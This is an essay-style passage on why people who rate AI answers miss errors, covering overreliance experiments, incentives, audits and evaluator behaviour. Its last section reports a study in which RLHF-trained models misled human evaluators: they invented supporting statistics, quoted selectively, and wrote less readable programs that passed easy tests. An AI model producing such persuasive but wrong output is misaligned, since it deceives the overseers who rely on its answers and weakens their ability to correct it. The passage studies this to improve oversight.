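A study of students offers some indirect evidence on this gap. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), 32.6% of students reported not verifying an AI's output at all in team assignments, 25.2 percentage points more than in individual ones. The share who ran tests fell from 33.2% in individual assignments to 13.8% in team ones, while the share who reasoned through the output by hand hardly changed. A shared grade dilutes each student's *B*, much as shared responsibility reduced thought in the experiment by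 Petty, Harkins and Williams. But 61.4% reported no verification in the first team project and far fewer did in later ones, so something about that first project may explain much of the difference between team and individual assignments.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their maze studies to test a rule of this kind. In their framework, a person either engages with the task, by solving it or checking the AI's suggestion, or relies on the AI. Each maze had four possible exits. The simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilots. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, but participants learned during training whether their answers were right.

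Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The second group could check the suggestion by following the line, without searching the maze.

In the first study, 340 people worked on easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50) mazes. Without the line, they accepted wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes than in easy ones, as we would expect if checking takes more effort in larger mazes. The line made no difference in easy mazes, where checking took little effort, but reduced overreliance in hard ones. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes, but found no reliable one. Need for cognition did not change the effect of the line in hard mazes, though there was some sign in an unplanned analysis that it did in medium ones.

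Harder mazes may lower *d* as well as raise *c*. The researchers excluded every medium or hard maze that all six people in a pretest solved, so some participants may have searched for the exit, failed, and fallen back on the AI's suggestion. They would count as overreliant even though they had tried to check.

The second study used the same mazes but gave a further 170 people the route in words ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace themselves. In both medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and did no better than people who had no explanation. They apparently had little reason to use an explanation that took work to follow.

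For the third study, the researchers made the AI's errors as obvious as they could. In one version the line stopped at the wall it should not have crossed, and in another it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion, an overreliance rate of 0%. But only 15 people saw it, and the study was exploratory. Even if 18% of people would accept a wrong suggestion at least once, a group of 15 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The blue line also appeared only when the AI was wrong, so it signaled the error directly. To add such a signal to chatbot answers, a developer would already have to know which ones were wrong.

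The fourth study varied *B* by paying 114 people 1 cent per correct answer on hard mazes in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. The researchers added one maze with a wrong suggestion to make the halves equal, which would put the AI's error rate at four in sixteen. With *d* at 0.8, a check was then worth 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. At the study's basic pay of $12 an hour, those amounts equal 30 seconds of work and less than one second of work.

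Yet a fiftyfold bonus had a smaller effect than the highlighted line (0.93 versus 2.47 on the scale of the researchers' statistical models). Everyone experienced both rates, and the contrast may have made the higher one more motivating. An evaluator who has known only one rate might respond less. Money also can't be all of *B*, because people in the earlier studies were paid nothing extra for correct answers and still caught more errors when the line made this easy. Some said they enjoyed the mazes.

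The fifth study measured how much 76 people would pay for an explanation, using effort discounting, the method that Westbrook, Kester and Braver applied to memory tasks. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or earn less and also get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation drawn as a line in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more credits (roughly 2 cents) for the line than for written directions.

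People paid extra for the line in medium mazes, even though the first study had found no reliable effect on overreliance there. They may have been paying to save effort rather than to be more accurate. If so, a tool that makes checking easier might let evaluators finish sooner but make just as many errors.

The experiments support the rule's directions for *c* and *B*, with some qualifications. The first three studies shared participants, so they are less independent than they look. Every highlighted line exposed the error to anyone who followed it, whereas a chatbot's explanation may contain the same mistake as its answer. Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues had begun two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, which are closer to an evaluator's work. They saw no large effect, stopped early and didn't report the figures. They suspect that even the five-paragraph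 version was too easy, since many participants said they had skimmed it or searched it for key words. That is plausible, but the best evidence for the rule still comes from mazes, a task that few evaluators will ever do.

### What people say about their own checking

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, using open-ended questions. Among those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. A quarter described checking more when a mistake would have worse consequences. In another survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check.

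One of Ryser and colleagues' participants came close to stating the rule, reporting that they were more likely to verify an answer when an error would have a greater impact, when the answer seemed more illogical, and when they were less able to judge it from their own knowledge. The first two conditions correspond to *B* and *p*. The third conflicts with the idea that ability encourages checking, but it makes sense if knowledge replaces verification, since an expert who can see that a dose is right gains little by looking it up.

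These self-reports probably overstate how much participants check. Some participants who said they always verified also admitted to relying on AI summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

Users can also avoid the effort of checking by not using the chatbot, an option evaluators often lack. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), people who assumed that a chatbot's output was wrong until they had checked it sometimes stopped using it for tasks it could have done. It saved them time only if prompting, verifying and repairing took less work than the old method. A user who checks her own essay also gets the whole benefit, so we can learn little from her answers about how large *B* is for someone rating a stranger's essay.

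### Review when the workload doubles

Checking is a regular part of the job at software companies. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging them into the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI.

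The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

A typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, but approved about twice as many without comment. Since the total had tripled, the number of pull requests that no reviewer commented on roughly quadrupled. The rule can explain this. Time spent on one review now delayed another, so *c* rose even if the code was no harder to read. Reviewers may also have lowered their *p* because a bot had already looked at the change.

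But part of the decline wasn't the reviewers' choice, because late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers may also have read a change carefully before approving it without comment. And they didn't neglect AI-written code, which drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The research that *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes is also mixed. One team found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and another found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

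The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Reviewers may have dropped the checks that mattered least, which would be sensible under the rule. Or the damage may take longer to appear, and He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects. The study covered one company and had no random assignment, so it can't show which explanation is right. Its reviewers will probably work with the code afterwards, so they have more reason to care than most evaluators do.

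### Can people apply the rule?

The cost-benefit account doesn't assume that evaluators multiply probabilities in their heads. Vasconcelos and colleagues call overreliance a strategic choice, but they also write that people weigh costs and benefits subconsciously. Their experiments can't establish whether the choice is deliberate, because behaviour shifted with costs and rewards, and a habit learned from past costs and rewards would shift too.

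Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed in 2013 that the brain estimates the expected value of control, which is the likely payoff from concentrating on a task minus the cost of doing so, and that people use this estimate to choose what to concentrate on and how hard. An evaluator likewise chooses how far to check. Suppose the chance of an error is *p* = 0.2, catching one is worth *B* = $0.50, and ten seconds of checking would find half of all errors, while another twenty would raise this to 80%. The first ten seconds are worth 5 cents and take about 4 cents of time. The next twenty are worth only 3 cents and take about 8, so she should look briefly for the most likely fault and then stop.

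The economist Christopher Sims developed the theory of rational inattention, in which people have limited attention and choose which information to use it on. Economists often assume that information takes more attention the more uncertainty it removes, so confirming an answer that is almost certainly right should take little. This seems wrong for evaluators, since opening a source and finding the right page takes as long for a reliable answer as for a dubious one. Both theories can, however, explain why an evaluator would knowingly let some errors through.

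The idea that people weigh the cost and benefit of checking each answer doesn't fit easily with people who check everything or nothing. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with a chatbot's help and could consult other sources. Eighty-two people consulted them for all six questions and 63 for none, the two most common patterns. People may differ so much in the benefit (*B*) and cost (*c*) of checking that the differences between questions rarely matter. They may also settle on a policy at the start and stop weighing each answer, which would make it hard to direct their effort to the answers that need it.

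Evaluators' estimates can also be wrong. In the pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify the solution to a simple problem, and 68.2% felt able to verify the solution to a difficult one. These figures measure participants' beliefs about *d*, not *d* itself. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) found no significant correlation between using a verification tactic and answering correctly. This could be because the tactics were weak or because people mainly checked the questions they found hard. Evaluators also have to guess *c* before they open the source.

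A display of the AI's uncertainty can improve her estimate of *p*. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw one kind of display consulted outside sources more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Without such help, *p* is hard to learn from experience, because she misses the errors that would correct her estimate. An evaluator who believes that one answer in fifty is wrong will spend two seconds on each and find almost no errors. If the real figure is one in five, she won't find out until someone shows her the wrong answers she approved.

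## Motivation: what pay, feedback and accountability change

An employer that knows which answers are wrong can show an evaluator the mistakes she missed. It can also pay her for correct verdicts, or make her explain her verdicts to someone who knows the subject. In the checking rule, feedback corrects her estimate of *p*, the chance that an answer is wrong, while a bonus or a demanding reviewer raises *B*, what a right verdict is worth to her. These measures suit an evaluator like Tom, who could find the fault but doesn't look for it.

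### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test family, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could open a chatbot beside each puzzle and ask it whatever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

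In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory attempted puzzles with or without access to a chatbot. Those without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened it for just over half of the puzzles, and when they did and its answer was wrong, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than those without access (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot, but people with access still did much better when it was right than when it was wrong.

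The third experiment tested the effect of motivation in 450 people recruited online. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The others got no bonus or feedback. Everyone did one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after opening the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
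| Solved the puzzle, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle, no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

A bonus and feedback together doubled the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong advice, though they still adopted more than half of it. They also adopted its right answers a little more often than the other group (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than simply trusting the chatbot less.

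Without a chatbot (the last row of the table), accuracy rose by 22 points, more than the 15-point rise when the chatbot was wrong. So the bonus and feedback probably made people work harder on the puzzles themselves. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents will reject the chatbot's answer of "10 cents" even without being suspicious of the chatbot. An evaluator can do the same by solving the task independently, which is practical for a short puzzle but rarely for a summary with twelve citations.

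Shaw and Nave released the paper as a preprint in January 2026. It was still a working paper at the end of April, when Dolan (2026) reported on it for the psychology news site PsyPost in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*.

### Following wrong advice and being misled by it

The chatbot misled people less often than the figure of 79.8% suggests, because many of them would have given its wrong answer anyway. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

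Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. People opened the chatbot for 52.8% of these puzzles. If it affected them only when they opened it, a rough estimate of the loss is 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points per opening. Out of 100 people who opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer, about 80 adopted it, but only about 27 more failed the puzzle than would have failed without the chatbot.

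Following the chatbot wasn't a bad policy either. People with access to it solved 51% of the puzzles, averaged over right and wrong advice, which was slightly more than people without it. Participants in the first experiment also got no feedback showing that this chatbot was unreliable, and may have expected it to be as good as the ones they used at home. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a Wharton Executive Education article based on interviews with Shaw and Nave, accepts that deferring to an AI may be entirely rational in structured tasks where it is more accurate than people. *What does the CRT measure?* (Levy, 2022) similarly argues that poor performance on the puzzles may come from rational processes.

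The rise from 20.0% to 42.3% is harder to interpret because both rates count only the puzzles for which people chose to open the chatbot. People with a bonus and feedback may have opened it for different puzzles, perhaps to compare its answer with one they had already worked out. The accuracy figures in the table include every puzzle, so they avoid this problem. They support a benefit from combining a bonus with feedback, but a smaller one than "doubled" suggests.

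In studies of rating work, showing people a ready-made AI answer is more realistic than letting them decide whether to consult a live chatbot, because an evaluator always has the answer in front of her. Shaw told Dolan that researchers should let people decide, because showing them a ready-made answer isn't the same thing. His recommendation is a good way to study users.

### Pay without feedback

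Shaw and Nave's third experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Feedback alone might have been enough, since participants would have learned within a few puzzles that the chatbot was often wrong.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied pay without adding feedback on each question. They asked people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. They chose details that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In three of their five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

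When wrong advice was available, pay raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% in one experiment, from 11% to 16% in the next and from 7% to 14% in the last. Paid participants also asked for advice less often in the two experiments where it was optional. But paid participants with access to wrong advice still gave only a little over half as many correct answers as those with no advice. Without the advice, people would not have been tempted by these wrong answers, so the drop is better evidence that wrong advice can displace what people know.

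Pay had less effect on people's willingness to admit ignorance. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as an answer does on an evaluator's form. Unpaid participants declined to answer 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. Pay raised the rate with advice to 7%. In an earlier experiment, access to advice raised unpaid participants' average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. An employer who lets evaluators skip answers they can't judge should therefore not expect them to skip many, even if a wrong verdict costs them money.

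The gain from pay alone was 5 to 7 points, compared with the 15 points that Shaw and Nave found with pay and feedback together. Feedback may not explain all of the difference, because the bonuses and tasks also differed. People can work out the price of a ball, but they have to remember the colour of a uniform or look it up, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers. Separating the effects of pay and feedback would require four groups doing the same task, with pay, feedback, both or neither.

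Much larger payments don't seem to improve accuracy much either. In a study published in 2023, Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for doing well on reasoning problems, including some from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The students spent about 40% longer on the problems than they did for ordinary stakes, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

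### Does this need a third system?

Shaw and Nave explain their results by adding a System 3, artificial cognition outside the brain, to the intuitive System 1 and the deliberate System 2. In their view, cognitive surrender goes beyond a cognitive miser's wish to save effort, because the person stops constructing an answer and adopts the AI's judgement as their own.

Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, reply that this is ordinary deference. A patient who accepts a confident doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning does the same thing, and nobody has proposed a new mental system to explain that. Ganapini and colleagues expect that Shaw and Nave would have found the same results with a confident human adviser. They also see a contradiction in the theory, since people can surrender only to something outside themselves, and an outside source isn't a system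 of the mind.

Ganapini and colleagues have a stake in the dispute because they defend a rival theory, in which AI acts as a "System 0" that filters information before people start thinking. They haven't tested their prediction about human advisers. They also cite an experiment by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot in which AI amplified people's biases more than other people did, which is some evidence against the claim that the source makes no difference. Shaw argues in the Wharton article that an AI differs from a human expert because it is available at any time on any subject and rarely admits doubt.

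Those differences matter, but the checking rule already accounts for them. Constant availability makes an answer easier to get, and a confident tone lowers the user's estimate of *p*. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more also followed more of its wrong advice, as the rule would predict. To make the case for a System 3, Shaw and Nave would need a result that these quantities can't explain, such as a difference in how people treat advice from an AI and from a human when they trust both equally and find both equally easy to consult.

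### What pay buys in crowd work

Labeling images and transcribing text online are closer to rating than solving puzzles is. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported on workers who put traffic-camera pictures in chronological order. Better-paid workers sorted more sets but were no more accurate. Workers at every pay level thought they deserved somewhat more than they got, so the better-paid ones apparently felt no better rewarded. In a second experiment, which used word puzzles, paying for each completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found.

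The pay for the pictures didn't depend on accuracy. A higher flat fee gives a worker a reason to do more tasks but barely changes *B* for each one, so the result is roughly what the checking rule predicts. An AI company that doubles its fee per rating should likewise expect to get its ratings done faster. It may also attract or keep better evaluators, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

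In experiments published in 2015, Chien-Ju Ho, Aleksandrs Slivkins, Siddharth Suri and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan tied pay to the quality of work. Workers who could earn a bonus for good proofreading found more of the errors the researchers planted in a text. The bonus had to be big enough to notice, but the exact standard for earning it mattered little. In other tasks, such as reading handwriting, the bonus didn't improve the work.

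Ho and colleagues concluded that a bonus helps only when a task is effort-responsive, meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. A proofreader who rereads a page will find more errors, but someone who stares longer at an illegible word may still be unable to read it. The researchers suggest checking whether workers who spend longer on the task do better at it. An AI company could check this in its own records before it pays any bonuses, as long as it knows the right verdict for some of the answers. More effort would probably help people check twelve citations, but it would help almost no one judge a research-level proof. It would help Tom judge the grading program, but not Nadia.

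They also found that workers on a flat fee believed the client might refuse to pay for very poor work, so *B* is rarely exactly zero, even without a bonus. But an evaluator whose poor work looks careful runs little risk of being refused payment.

### When having to explain a judgement helps

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a judgement to somebody. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that it makes people think more carefully and self-critically only in fairly special conditions. The person should learn that she is accountable before she forms an opinion, and she should not know what her audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, want accuracy, care about how she reached the judgement and have a legitimate reason to ask.

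Common ways of reviewing evaluators fail to meet several of these conditions. An evaluator may know which answers her supervisor likes, learn of a review only after she has submitted a score, or have to defend the score but not how she reached it. It would be better to tell her in advance that a specialist she doesn't know will review how she checked some of the answers.

According to Lerner and Tetlock, the right kind of accountability reduces errors that come from too little thought, provided that people can avoid them without special training. But it can make other errors worse. Tetlock and Richard Boettger reported in 1989 that accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details in a description, apparently because they tried to use all the information they had. An evaluator who expects to defend her score might similarly count the length, layout and number of references as well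 as the facts, and so be more influenced by cues than a colleague who looked only at the dose.

Marcoccia and colleagues compare their bonuses with accountability in a 2000 experiment on automated aids by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Participants in a simulated flight task accepted fewer wrong recommendations from a computer when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Accountability made people attend to what they were accountable for, so an employer who holds evaluators accountable for speed, or for filling in every box, may not get the same benefit.

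### Making people think first

Employers can also change the order of the work instead of the evaluator's motives. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was sometimes wrong. The researchers tried three designs that discouraged people from accepting the suggestion immediately. In one, people chose a replacement themselves before they saw the AI's. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the last, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

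People in these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But the designs didn't eliminate overreliance, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people high in need for cognition more, although people low in it probably needed more help. In Dolan's article, Shaw similarly advises users to form their own answer first and then use the AI to challenge it.

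This advice is harder to follow in rating work. An evaluator who has to write her own program before seeing the AI's will spend an hour on a task her employer scheduled for ten minutes. It is also unclear what to compare. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most research on overreliance has used multiple-choice decisions with one correct option, and a 500-word answer has no single correct version.

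A simpler step might be to have evaluators commit to a test instead of an answer. Before the form displays the grading program, they could enter two or three marks and the grades the program should return for them. Because halves should be rounded up, many people would think of 62.5 and write down 63. When the program returns 62, they can see that something is wrong without judging the code. This would work only for answers that evaluators can test, and it would take an experiment to find out whether people choose useful tests or easy ones.

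### Paying evaluators to agree

An employer can pay a bonus for correct verdicts only if it knows which verdicts are correct. Since it usually doesn't, it may pay evaluators for agreeing with each other, on the assumption that careful people will converge on the truth, but they may instead converge on an answer that takes less effort to reach.

Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same answers separately, and each earns 10 cents whenever their verdicts match. A careful check costs an evaluator a cent's worth of effort and leads to the right verdict 90% of the time. Alternatively, she can approve every answer that has references and reject the rest. This costs nothing and is right 70% of the time. If both of them check and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), which makes 82%. If both go by the references, they always agree. If only one of them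 checks, they agree 66% of the time. The table gives Ana's average earnings per answer, minus the cost of her effort. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Ben checks | Ben goes by the references |
|---|---|---|
| Ana checks | 7.2 cents | 5.6 cents |
| Ana goes by the references | 6.6 cents | 10 cents |

Ana earns more by doing the same as Ben, whether he checks or goes by the references. If both go by the references, they are better off than two careful evaluators would be. They don't have to conspire to do this, because if most evaluators already go by the references, a newcomer who checks will see her agreement score fall and may work out why.

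Economists have designed payment rules that remove the reward for approving everything. One method takes the rate at which two evaluators' verdicts match on the same answer and subtracts the rate at which they match on *different* answers, so people who approve everything score 100% minus 100%, or zero. It doesn't stop Ana and Ben from going by the references. If half of the answers are right and half have references, two careful evaluators score 82 − 50 = 32 points, and two who go by the references score 100 − 50 = 50. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown showed in 2016 that payment for agreement can't avoid this problem whenever evaluators can coordinate on some feature of what they are judging that takes little effort to check.

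The employer can instead audit some verdicts, using answers that experts have already judged. Suppose it pays a dollar for each correct verdict on an audited answer and a flat fee for all the others, so Ana's pay no longer depends on what Ben does. Checking raises her chance of being right from 70% to 90%, which adds 20 cents to her expected pay on an audited answer. If checking costs her one cent, it is worth doing as long as she expects the employer to audit more than one answer in twenty.

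Adding a reward for agreement would weaken the incentive to check. If the employer also paid a dollar for each match on the unaudited answers, and Ben went by the references, the employer would have to audit about 65% of the answers before Ana gained anything by checking. Gao and colleagues proved more generally that auditing alone gives evaluators stronger incentives to judge carefully, with fewer audited answers, than many schemes that combine audits with payment for agreement.

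Audits may cover mostly simple answers, because experts can settle those most easily. An evaluator may then be rewarded for checking capital cities but learn nothing about checking medical summaries. She will also save her effort for the audited answers if she can recognise them. But if the employer tells her the results, an audit gives her the feedback she otherwise lacks.

### Evaluators who ask a chatbot

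Ana and Ben could also reach near-perfect agreement by pasting every answer into the same chatbot and submitting its verdict. This takes a few seconds, and the chatbot will write the required reasons too. An employer who demands longer explanations to encourage careful thought may therefore make the chatbot more attractive.

Some evaluators use AI for this work. A 2026 International Business Times article reports that some OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI on ChatGPT training tasks. The firings don't show how common the practice is, since an employer can dismiss only the people it catches.

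The best estimates of how often crowd workers use language models to do their work come from a related task, writing summaries. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked 44 crowd workers to shorten summaries of medical research, and estimated from the text and from keystrokes that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model. In a larger study with other colleagues, they put the share at about 30%, and roughly halved it by asking workers not to use such models and making it harder to copy and paste. Writing a summary takes more effort than giving a score, so evaluators who only choose between two answers may have less reason to use a model. Those who must write several sentences about each choice probably have a similar reason to Veselovsky's workers. These figures may not reflect current practice, because chatbots have become far better and more familiar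 since 2023.

A chatbot may judge answers better than a tired evaluator who relies on the references, but it isn't reliable even on simple judgements. Marcoccia and colleagues planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to confirm their own decisions about which participants had declined to answer. They dropped the plan because both models were unreliable at this, although two people applying the same rule agreed almost every time.

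The employer's main problem is that it pays for a human judgement and unknowingly receives a chatbot's verdict, which it could have got for much less. Agreement between evaluators won't reveal the substitution, because it goes up when they all use the same model. An audit will reveal it only if the chatbot misjudges the audited answers. If those are easy answers that experts can settle quickly, an evaluator who pastes everything into a chatbot may earn the full bonus.

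## Ability: evaluators who try and still approve wrong answers

Bonuses, feedback and demanding reviewers help an evaluator who could find a mistake if she looked for it. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested evaluators who had good reason to look. They paid more for correct verdicts, removed careless people beforehand and measured how hard the others worked. The evaluators still approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF than before. This is an early result on small models, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the increase may be a different size in current systems.

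### Thirty-five readers and ten programmers

The readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students hired through the freelancing site Upwork. Each saw a long passage, a question about it, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it had chosen. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The programmers, students with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own inputs. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one given with full confidence.

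Wen and colleagues had each candidate judge ten practice items, then kept 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. They dropped readers who were often wrong, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They also dropped programmers who seemed to be submitting a chatbot's verdicts or whose tests were malformed. The results therefore come from people who had shown some care.

The evaluators judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and nobody judged the same question twice. For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot replies.

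| | False positive rate, before → after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model fitted to similar verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, reward model fitted to chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. The model's accuracy barely improved. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

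Evaluators could answer "not sure", and the researchers counted this as disagreeing with the model, so an evaluator who was unsure about a wrong answer counted as having caught it. Some of the rise may therefore come from unsure evaluators starting to lean towards approval. But on the passages, evaluators also approved more wrong answers with full confidence.

When evaluators approved wrong answers on the programs, they mostly did so at 75% confidence. Their doubt was probably real, because claiming 75% lowered their expected pay. Someone who was 60% sure could expect $5.80 from claiming full confidence and only $3.20 from claiming 75%.

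After RLHF, 71% and 76% of the readers in the two passage set-ups made more mistakes, as did nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people can't explain the results either. The programmers' result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049) because there were so few of them.

### Did the evaluators stop trying?

Evaluators might approve wrong answers because they make too little effort to check them. Chaiken's model and the checking rule both predict that if RLHF makes answers look better, an evaluator may feel sure sooner and stop checking. Wen and colleagues therefore compared evaluators' effort before and after RLHF.

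The readers used the full three minutes in both conditions. The programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on post-RLHF programs and 540 seconds on earlier ones. They also wrote slightly more tests for the post-RLHF programs, and more varied ones, but still made many more mistakes.

This is good evidence against laziness as the cause of the rise. If laziness were the cause, readers would have put less effort into judging the later answers, but nothing the researchers measured went down. Saving effort would also have been easy, because readers were paid per verdict and could have submitted after twenty seconds and still earned at least $1.50.

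The bonus alone hardly explains why the evaluators kept checking. At $15 an hour, three minutes are worth 75 cents, so checking for that long would pay only if it raised the chance of a correct verdict by at least 50 percentage points. They may have taken pride in the work, or worried about losing it after seeing how the practice round went.

Time spent is a poor measure of how thoroughly someone checks an answer, because a reader can spend the same three minutes searching the passage for evidence or rereading a persuasive argument.

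The readers also failed partly because they had only three minutes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The readers could get through a fifth of an average passage at most, and they also had to read the question and the argument. The people who established the correct answers had no time limit. An employer can fix this part of the problem by giving evaluators more time.

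A comparison of two conditions also doesn't show whether more effort would have helped in either. The programmers could perhaps have caught more faults by writing harder tests, but their times don't show whether they couldn't think of any or didn't think it was worth the effort. To find out, a researcher could give some programmers an hour, or a much larger bonus, and see whether their false positive rate fell.

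### How the wrong answers got through

The evaluators' written reasons for their verdicts suggest how the answers given after RLHF misled them. For one passage, about open-access journals, the model gave the same wrong answer before and after RLHF. Its supporting argument was general at first, but after RLHF it included what looked like quotations from economic studies, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues say that the model fabricated this evidence. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as her reason.

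An evaluator could expose an invented quotation by searching the passage for it. Selective quotation is harder to catch because the quoted words are in the passage. One question was whether the Belphins, beings in a story, were robots or an alien race. Both versions of the model wrongly chose the alien race and quoted fragments of the story in support. An evaluator noticed that the earlier model's fragment didn't rule out robots, but found the later model's selection convincing.

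The earlier model's contradictions also made its errors easier to spot. In one case it argued at length for one answer and then offered support for the other, and the evaluator pointed this out. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their reasoning errors were subtler, so an evaluator who looked only for contradictions would have found fewer. Like the strong arguments in persuasion experiments, these arguments were coherent without being true.

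Evaluators approved the wrong programs mainly because the programs passed their tests. In one example, a program passed all four of an evaluator's tests and she said she was 100% sure it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests that came with the problem. If she had picked four of those at random, the program would have passed all four only about once in 200 tries, so her tests must have been much easier than average. Wen and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, but they describe the pattern as common and say that wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the evaluator's first test.

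The training method makes this less surprising. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests of each problem, to imitate the simple tests that people had written in a pilot. Evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed those two tests, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts. They correlated at only 0.49 with whether the program was actually correct.

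The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named blocks that each do one job) and more tangled branches. An evaluator who can't follow the logic has to rely on tests, and these programs tended to pass simple ones. One later program passed 32.6% of the problem's own tests, compared with 58.1% for the earlier model's program. Yet the evaluator caught only the earlier program, because its clear structure showed that it missed a case.

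Many of the programmers first looked for lines that might crash on unusual input. One problem was to determine whether a cinema cashier who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier program read the entries for the two people ahead in the queue without checking that there were two, and an evaluator spotted this at once. The later program was also wrong, but it had no such line. It passed all five tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator approved it.

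### A re-examination of the training

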